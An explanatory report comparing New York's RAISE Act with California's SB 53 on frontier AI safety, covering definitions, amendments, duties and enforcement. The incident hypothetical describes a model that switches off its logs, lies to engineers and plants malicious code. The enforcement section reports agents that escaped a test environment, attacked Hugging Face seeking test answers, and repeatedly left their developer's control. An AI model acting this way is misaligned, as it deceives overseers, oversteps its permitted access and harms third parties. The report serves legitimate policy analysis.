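# Hochul's claim that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 set a unified AI safety benchmark

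## What Hochul and the bill's sponsors said, and what the two laws require

California and New York have each enacted a law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, but companies do not have to comply with it until 1 January 2027. Both laws work mainly through disclosure. Companies that build the largest models must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and report certain serious incidents to the state.

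### The statements and their dates

In a release her office issued on the day of the signing, Hochul said that the law builds on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", while the federal government lags behind (quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). On X the same day, she extended her claim from those few states to the whole country: "New York is setting the national standard for strong, sensible AI regulation" (quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). Both statements came about a week after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.

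The RAISE Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, used the phrase "de facto national standard" before Hochul made her claim. A de facto standard is a rule that companies follow everywhere although it binds them only in some places. On 29 September 2025, welcoming Newsom's signature of SB 53, the sponsors wrote that California and New York "can act to create" such a standard in the absence of federal leadership (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). They were describing a possibility, since Hochul had not yet signed the New York bill, which the legislature had passed in June 2025. That bill was stricter than SB 53, so the standard they had in mind would have combined two rather different laws. The bill's text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have forbidden a large developer to deploy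 a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

By December, the bill's sponsors were stressing that New York's law went further than California's. Bores said the negotiations had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety" but only a first step. Gounardes told the news outlet City & State that "we have passed now the strongest law in the country". Their joint release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), listed protections beyond California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

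### How the June bill became the final law

New York governors often bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. As Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, explain, the governor agrees to sign instead of vetoing, on condition that lawmakers then pass the changes the two sides have settled on. These changes are called chapter amendments. The bill histories at Open States and in BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* supply most of the dates:

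- 12 June 2025: both houses pass the RAISE Act.
- 9 December 2025: the bill goes to Hochul.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs it in its June wording, with changes agreed.
- 6 January 2026: lawmakers introduce the agreed changes, which become Senate Bill 8828.
- 11 March 2026: the Assembly passes the amending bill.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs it.
- 1 January 2027: the amended law takes effect.

In December, Hochul signed the bill that the legislature had passed in June and, on the same day, announced the deal to amend it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, repeals and replaces the article that the June bill had added to state law, and there would have been nothing to repeal if Hochul had signed the amended text in December. Some reports confused the signed bill with the deal. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, wrote that the "final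 text approved by Hochul" in December was milder than the one the legislature had passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) noted reports that Hochul had signed the original version, but it also described the agreed fines as if they were already law, along with an annual independent audit that the signed text does not contain.

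The start date caused similar confusion. Under the June wording, the act took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, so Berman and Oberfield expected enforcement in spring 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* accordingly gives 19 March 2026 as the date the act came into force. That count is correct, and Hochul signed the amendment postponing the start to January 2027 eight days later. Read literally, the June text was therefore in force in New York for about a week in March. This now has little practical importance, since the amendment replaced that text.

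New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act from January. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. DIGIT, the office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law, has opened registration for large developers.

### Why the same law could be both "unified" and "the strongest"

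The negotiations explain much of the difference in tone between Hochul and the sponsors. According to Route Fifty, Hochul first proposed replacing the entire June bill with text taken nearly word for word from SB 53. In her approval message, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Technology lobbyists had also argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies would know which rules applied to them. The legislators lost most of their own text but won back several stricter terms. Hochul therefore emphasized the California wording she had sought, while the sponsors emphasized the additions they had secured.

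The two descriptions are compatible if New York's law is California's plus additional duties, which is the natural reading of Hochul's "builds on". But each added duty that makes New York's law stronger also makes the two laws less uniform. Where New York is stricter, the benchmark for a company working in both states is New York's rather than a shared one.

Outside readers disagree in the same way. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". Berman and Oberfield thought the deal took New York no further in substance than SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with Gounardes's boast. By contrast, the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls the result "another unique state standard" and cites the reporting deadline as one of the differences. When Hochul signed the amendment in March, her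 words as quoted by the law firm Davis Polk were more modest than in December: "a strong and sensible standard for frontier AI safety".

### Whom the laws cover

The two laws are most alike in their definitions. This comparison uses S. 8828 for New York and, for California, the copy of the statute in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Both laws define a foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together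 with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are outside both definitions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York. Because of the revenue test, a start-up with billions in investment but few sales could train a frontier model and still be exempt from the heaviest duties.

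Most of those duties turn on "catastrophic risk", which both statutes define in the same words. The definition has two parts, and a risk must meet both. One is scale: the risk must be a foreseeable and material one that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The other is the way the harm comes about. The model must do one of these things:

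- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A cyberattack that a model carried out unsupervised, causing $200 million of damage and hurting nobody, would be too small to count. A $2 billion accident that resulted from a model's bad engineering advice would not count either, despite its size, because bad advice is not on the list. The statutes also exclude information already publicly available in similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

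Summaries often omit this structure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the scale of harm and the kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any expert help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however few people it endangered. Davis Polk's summary of the New York law uses the June bill's wording, harm "caused or materially enabled" by the developer. The current law's test is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm, which is arguably easier to meet.

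### What both laws require

Four duties are common to the two laws.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Publish it, follow it and review it at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones must include more | Publish it by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed |
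| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Report to the state; if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, alert a suitable authority within 24 hours |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Send it to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |

Both laws centre on the framework. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes in response, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). It must also address the chance that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight.

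However, neither statute sets the thresholds. Each developer writes its own, and the law then requires it to comply with them. Two companies could therefore tolerate quite different levels of danger and both be within the law. Even if the statutes were identical, the "benchmark" would require developers to answer the same questions without holding them to the same level of safety.

A smaller frontier developer's transparency report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can put all of this in the system card, the technical document labs already tend to publish with a new model.

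Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A theft of weights that caused no death or injury would therefore not be reportable under the first category. The fourth kind, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

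Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and will go to DIGIT in New York. Both laws exempt these reports and the summaries on internal use from public records requests, so the public sees mostly what developers publish themselves. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Three readings of the claim

"Unified benchmark" and "national standard" could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

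- The two laws impose the same rules. Anyone can check this by comparing the texts. The definitions above favour it, and the reporting deadlines already count against it.
- One compliance programme satisfies both laws. This can hold even where the rules differ, since a company that always reports within 72 hours also meets a 15-day deadline. Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their California procedures for New York, but also to check their incident reporting against the shorter limit.
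- Developers across the country follow these rules, whether or not either state could compel them to. Here the texts are not enough. It depends on how far the two laws reach and on what companies actually do.

Hochul's release needs only one of the first two to be true. The post on X and the sponsors' September statement need the third.

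## How closely the amended New York law matches California's

The New York legislature passed its own bill in June 2025, but the amended law is close to a copy of California's. Much of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) word for word, including an opening finding that the major developers already publish frontier AI frameworks voluntarily.

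Several of the remaining differences date from the June bill. It already had the 72-hour reporting deadline, the restriction to models with a link to New York, the exemption for universities and the clause that lets a developer blame someone else for a harm. It also had higher fines for repeat violations, which the amendments cut to a tenth of their original size. The amendments added the registration requirement, the fee that pays for the regulator and the regulator's power to make rules.

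### What the amendments changed

| Subject | June 2025 bill | Amended law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies with the full set of duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Frontier models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing; also models distilled from these for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
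| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Deployment | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban |
| What the attorney general can seek | Up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, plus court orders | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

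Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The June bill therefore treated an expensive distilled model as a frontier model, but the amended law has no such rule.

The change from computing costs to revenue matters most for young companies. Suppose a developer has $200 million in annual revenue and has spent $150 million on computing for one model above 10^26 operations. Under the June bill, it would have been a "large developer" that had to publish a safety protocol, could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and could have been fined up to $30 million. Under either state's current law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not need a frontier AI framework. Neither attorney general can fine it for ignoring the lighter duties it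 does have, because the penalty clauses in both statutes apply only to large frontier developers.

The example depends on how one counts the $150 million. The June bill, as the New York State Senate printed it, counted only the final training run, priced at published cloud rates. If the company had spent $60 million on experiments and failed runs, the remaining $90 million would have fallen below the threshold, and the bill would not have applied to the company.

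The revenue test also covers companies that the June bill would have missed. The June bill would not have covered a company with $5 billion in revenue whose only model above 10^26 operations cost $80 million to train, but both laws now cover it. As computing gets cheaper, there will be more such companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the June test as reaching a different and "potentially broader" set of companies, but "different" is the safer description given the companies that test missed.

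The amended law's lower casualty figure makes it stricter than the June bill on that point, but it covers a narrower range of harmful conduct. The June bill covered anything a model did unsupervised that would amount to a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. The amended law's list of conduct leaves out arson, for instance. If a model acting alone set a fire that destroyed $2 billion of property and hurt nobody, the June bill would have covered it, but the amended law would do so only if the model had also evaded its developer's or user's control.

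The amendments also removed many near misses from the reporting requirement. The June bill required a developer to report stolen model weights, a critical failure of its controls or unauthorized use of a model whenever the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the amended law, as under California's, the only reportable event that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer. The "demonstrable evidence" test comes from the June bill, although Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* attributes it to the amended law.

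The amendments also weakened the state's access to documents, a less noticed change. The June bill gave the attorney general the right to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions federal law required. It also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law requires developers to keep the unredacted text of what they publish for five years, but it gives the state no express right to demand that text.

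The legislature dropped the RAISE Act's annual outside audit and its protections for employees who report dangers before the bill reached Hochul, although both are often counted among the provisions that the amendments removed. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* attributes both removals to the amendments, and a summary in the National Law Review lists the employee protections as part of the signed act. Both provisions appear in the version that the New York State Senate first printed in March 2025 and in a revised Senate print, but not in the version that both houses passed.

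The March version also capped fines at 5% of computing costs for a first violation and 15% for later ones. For the developer that spent $150 million, the caps would have been $7.5 million and $22.5 million.

### What still differs

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. That is very nearly right, but California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Gluck doubts that the different verb matters much in practice, though it may indicate a greater interest in what companies actually do. A framework detailed enough for New York will also satisfy California.

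The other differences are easier to see side by side.

| Subject | California | New York | For a company in both states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Meet New York's deadline |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the regulator agrees to | Get New York's agreement |
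| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, share of the regulator's costs, $1,000 a day for failing to file | Extra duty in New York |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; notices to staff; anonymous channel at large developers | Nothing in the act | Extra duty in California |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Greater exposure in New York |
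| New requirements by regulation | No general power | Regulator may add reporting and publication requirements | New York's duties may grow |
| Territory | No express limit | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | No extra work |
| Universities | No exemption | Exemption for academic research at accredited institutions in New York | No extra work |
| Blame for harm | No clause | Large developer may argue that someone else is responsible | No extra work |

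A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model transfers. A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

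The prohibition on operating probably matters more to a company than the daily penalty. A developer that failed to file for a whole year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

California's SB 53 adds protections for employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person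 anyway.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls these provisions an enforcement mechanism for the transparency duties. That seems right, because an outsider can check whether a framework exists but can seldom tell whether the company follows it. New York will rely on the same kind of self-written framework without similar protection for the people best placed to report a breach, though the RAISE Act leaves employees' rights under other laws untouched. Whistleblower protection is the one difference where California is plainly stricter, which counts against Gounardes's description of New York's law as the strongest in the country.

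The last three rows of the table matter less than their legal wording suggests. The territorial limit does not exempt a company that offers a model nationwide, because the company deploys it partly in New York. The university exemption covers only institutions in New York and Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, so a Californian university that trained a frontier model would not be exempt in either state. The clause about blame preserves the argument that someone else caused the harm, but it creates no new defence. That argument would rarely rebut a charge, because the attorney general's fines punish failures to publish, report truthfully or follow a framework.

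### One incident under both deadlines

Suppose a large frontier developer uses a new model to maintain its own software. On Monday 1 March 2027, engineers notice gaps in the model's activity logs. By 10 a.m. on Wednesday, they have recovered files showing that the model switched off the logging, told them logging was still on, and meanwhile built hacking tools nobody had asked for. At 4 p.m. on Friday, the company's safety committee concludes that the deception was a critical safety incident.

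New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred, or from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The engineers had enough information on Wednesday morning, so the report is due by 10 a.m. on Saturday 6 March, 18 hours after the committee decides. The company might argue that the 72 hours began with the committee's decision, which would give it until Monday afternoon. The statute joins the two triggers with "or" and does not specify which prevails. But if a company could always wait for its own committee, the reasonable-belief trigger would have no purpose, so Saturday is the safe deadline.

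California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 does not define "discovering". The deadline is 18 March if the count starts on Wednesday and 20 March if it starts on Friday, at least 12 days after New York's in either case.

A single report can satisfy both laws. Both require the same four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. The developer can send the same document to both states on Saturday and amend it under either law as it learns more. The drawback is that California also receives an account written early in the investigation. A developer that prefers to give California a fuller report later must keep the two accounts consistent, although both laws excuse a false statement made in good faith if it was reasonable at the time.

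If the engineers discovered at 2 p.m. on Thursday that the model had also planted working malicious code in a hospital's network, both laws would require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, by 2 p.m. on Friday. That authority does not have to be the office that receives incident reports, so a careful company would still file reports with both states.

### Whether a company can obey both laws

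A developer can obey both laws because neither prohibits anything the other requires. It can name its owners to New York and run the whistleblower channel California requires without violating either law. Both laws also let a developer redact from its published documents whatever it must withhold to comply with another state's law, and both describe their duties as cumulative with those under other laws.

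The laws still differ on federal contracts, which could cause problems for developers. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. The first version of the New York bill had a similar exception, but the amended law does not. Such a contract could therefore excuse a developer from a duty in California but not from the same duty in New York. The contract would then conflict with New York's law, and following California's law would not add to the conflict.

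One compliance programme can therefore satisfy both states, and Cooley considers a harmonized approach feasible. But complying with only one state's law would not be enough. A large developer that did only what SB 53 requires would break New York's law on 1 January 2027 by operating without a disclosure statement, while one that followed only the RAISE Act would have no whistleblower notices in its California offices. Hochul's "unified benchmark" is an accurate description of the framework and the transparency report, which are the core of both laws. For the rest, a company has to meet the stricter deadline and each state's additional duties.

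### DIGIT and its power to add requirements

The two states' requirements could also become less alike without new legislation. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would promote safety and transparency. The statute's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident and the delivery of frontier AI frameworks directly to the office. Such a rule could restore part of the access to documents that the June bill would have given the state.

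California's regulators have no equivalent power. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations that recognize federal reporting standards. The Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The shared definitions could also diverge if California's legislature accepted a recommendation and New York's did not make the same change.

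Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November 2026 the office opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the portal is behind a login and that the state's announcement names no company. Developers' names should become public, because the act requires the office to publish a list of those that have filed. Members of the public will be able to report incidents once the law takes effect.

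The same office could also help the two states work together. The RAISE Act lets it share incident reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would give officials the same information about incidents even while the deadlines differed.

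Other proposals would move New York's law further from California's. According to Spangler, Hochul has suggested that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a requirement appears to go beyond DIGIT's power to add reporting and publication requirements, so it would probably need a new law. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed successor to the act that would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources AI companies use. SB 53 contains neither measure. If the proposal passed, it would restore the outside audit that New York's legislature removed from the original bill in 2025.

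## Whether two state laws set a standard for the whole country

The two laws have set a de facto national standard only if companies also follow them in other states. Crediting California and New York with that result also requires evidence that the companies would have behaved differently without the laws. For frontier AI, the second condition is harder to meet than the first.

Future of Privacy Forum reports that Newsom, in his signing statement, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states and spoke of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". Unlike a de facto standard, a blueprint spreads only if other legislatures copy it.

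### How a local rule can spread

The political scientist David Vogel described both routes in *Trading Up* (1995), where he named the "California effect" after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers could not give up the California market, and once they had engineered cars to meet its limits, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Other states then adopted California's rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, made a similar argument about European Union rules in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that a local rule spreads through companies' own choices when the market is large, the regulator can enforce the rule, the rule is strict, companies cannot escape it by moving, and varying the product by place costs too much.

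California and New York meet three of these conditions fairly easily. About one in six Americans lives in the two states. Most other states have no frontier AI law, so almost any rule is strict by comparison. A developer would gain little by moving its offices, because offering a model in New York is enough to bring the developer under that state's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes SB 53 as also framed to reach beyond state borders. A company could block users in New York, as Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union in 2024. But it would lose a large market and save little work, since SB 53 would still require most of the same documents.

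That leaves enforcement and the cost of varying the product, and the second of these differs from duty to duty.

Bradford's theory also complicates Hochul's claim that New York is "setting the national standard". Under the theory, one state can set a de facto standard by itself, because a company that wants a single practice for the whole country adopts the strictest rule it faces. California had already required the framework and the transparency report before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. New York can therefore take credit for a national effect only where its law adds requirements that companies then follow nationwide.

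### Which duties reach the rest of the country

| Duty | Can a developer vary it by state? | Effect in states without such a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI framework | With difficulty, because it governs how the company builds and tests its models | Users get the same models, and anyone can read the framework |
| Transparency report | With difficulty, because one public document describes each model | Anyone can read it |
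| Critical safety incident report | Yes | Officials there receive nothing |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Yes | Officials there receive nothing |
| Registration (New York only) | Yes | Anyone can see which companies have registered |
| Whistleblower channel (California) | Yes, though one channel for all staff may be simpler | Depends on the company |

The framework is the best candidate for a national standard. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to apply to its frontier models, and a developer trains each model once for everybody. Suppose a company's framework commits it to adding a filter before it releases any model that could give expert help with a biological weapon. To offer Texans the model without the filter, the company would have to maintain a second version, and it would still be breaking its framework. It could in theory promise Texans less in the framework, but it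 would have to publish those weaker terms on its website.

A company has to report an incident only to the states that require it, and it files separately with each. Because the reports are confidential, officials elsewhere may never learn of the incident. But the systems a company needs to detect incidents are harder to confine to one state. A developer that must report to New York within 72 hours has a reason to monitor its models wherever they run.

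New York's additions, registration and the shorter deadline, both govern how developers deal with a state office, so they will change what developers send to that office more than how they treat users in other states.

### What developers were already doing

The leading developers published safety frameworks before either state required them. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. The European Union's AI Act gave them another reason to keep such documents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed its accompanying code of practice, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

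This history supports a serious objection to the sponsors' idea of a national standard set by states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, the European rules and voluntary industry policies up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". If the laws copied what companies were already doing, the fact that companies everywhere do what the laws require is weak evidence that the laws caused it. Most of these frameworks would probably exist today even if SB 53 had never passed.

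SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it publishes. Previously, a company could ignore its own voluntary policy without breaking any law of this kind. Because the framework covers models that people use throughout the country, users in other states also benefit from this requirement.

Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows how a company can manage the difference. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, meant to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers risks from the company's frontier models in general, so this approach doesn't require a new framework for each state. The drawback for the public is that a company can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which the law may not require it to follow.

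The duties most likely to spread across the country are largely ones that companies had already taken on. New duties, such as reporting incidents to a state office, mostly remain limited to the states that imposed them. This is a smaller effect than "national standard" suggests, though I would not call it a failure of the laws.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and both also called for federal legislation. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them. Vogel's theory would predict this, because a company that already bears the cost of a rule gains if its competitors must bear it too. The calls for federal legislation also suggest that neither company thought the two state laws already had the effect of a national one.

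### Illinois and the states that did not follow

In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared the California and New York bills with a third from Michigan. Newsom had vetoed another California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and all three bills avoided its most disputed parts, such as liability for developers. But they differed enough that the think tank concluded the debate over what should come next was unsettled.

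Phillips-Robins and Singer (February 2026) argued in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the "overwhelming convergence" of the two laws mattered more than their differences. Opponents of state regulation had predicted many conflicting state rules and large extra costs for developers, but neither had materialized for frontier AI. Phillips-Robins and Singer also pointed to transparency bills in Michigan and Utah that overlapped with SB 53 as signs that more states might adopt similar rules.

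Despite their bills, neither Michigan nor Utah is among the states with a frontier AI law in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), which lists California, New York and Illinois. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, also leaves them out of *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. (Its map caption lists New Jersey instead of Illinois as the third state, which looks like a mistake.) MultiState finds only a handful of bills on catastrophic AI risk each session, among thousands on AI. The conflicting rules that the industry feared are mostly about other uses of AI.

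Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. KPMG (2026) reports that Illinois based the law on those of California and New York, and that it shares their aim of reducing catastrophic risk from frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Illinois also went further. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies three additions:

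- Independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires.
- Whistleblower rules, including an anonymous channel with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, plus access to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.
- A ban on cities and local governments regulating frontier models themselves.

Most of the second addition is already in California's law. SB 53 requires large developers to provide the channel, the updates and the summaries, which the law firm presents as going beyond California. Only the hotline looks new. The ban on local rules also has a precedent in California. New York is the only one of the three states whose frontier AI law does not expressly stop a city from adding its own rules.

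The audit matters most. Like a framework, it is hard to confine to one state, because the auditor would examine how the company builds, tests and secures models that it offers everywhere. If the audits are thorough, Illinois could change developers' practices nationwide more than New York has, despite having a smaller population and acting last.

KPMG leans towards the view that a stricter third law confirms the common benchmark, suggesting that as states converge, their requirements "could effectively establish" a de facto national standard. The American Enterprise Institute also approves of the shared approach and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both judgements fit the core of the three laws, because the third legislature kept frameworks and incident reports when it could have chosen a quite different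 model, such as licensing or liability.

The case is weaker if "benchmark" means the full set of rules a company must meet. A developer that prepared only for California and New York now falls short in Illinois. Each new state can keep the core and add a duty, so a company working nationally has to follow the strictest provision on each subject. This is still a kind of national standard, with requirements ratcheting upward as Vogel's theory describes, but it is less like the single benchmark Hochul announced. She had sought that benchmark partly by cutting New York's bill back to California's text. The successor to the RAISE Act that New York lawmakers have proposed would require audits too, moving New York closer to Illinois and further from California.

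### Enforcement in California

Two states with the same legal text can also end up with different rules in practice if only one enforces it. California has had almost a year to enforce SB 53, but its most prominent action against an AI developer so far is based on other laws.

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The state's complaint alleges that the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His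 office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

California Attorney General Bonta sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance provisions as legal bases, but not SB 53. The remedies also suggest that the suit is not based on SB 53. Xinhua lists court orders, repayment of money, surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, whereas SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 could still come in indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids "unlawful" business practices and a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute to prove one.

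One likely reason for not suing under SB 53 directly is that the hack fell outside its definition of a critical safety incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover it and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, regards the narrower approach as a mistake. Under the law's definitions, a loss of control counts only if it injures someone. The only category that requires no harm, a model deceiving its developer, might apply if the agents concealed what they were doing, but breaking out of a test environment is not in itself deception.

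Another part of SB 53 comes closer to covering the complaint's allegations that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would violate SB 53 even if no one was hurt. The law's ban on misleading statements is narrower, covering catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

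New York will have the same gap from January, because the alignment Hochul negotiated copied California's definition. The June 2025 bill had a broader reporting rule and would probably have required a report of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If California did so alone, the two laws would diverge again.

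The suit also suggests that California can affect developers nationally without SB 53. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes a case largely about how OpenAI tests its models and what it told investigators. According to the complaint, the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. A court order to test models more safely would protect computer systems in every state.

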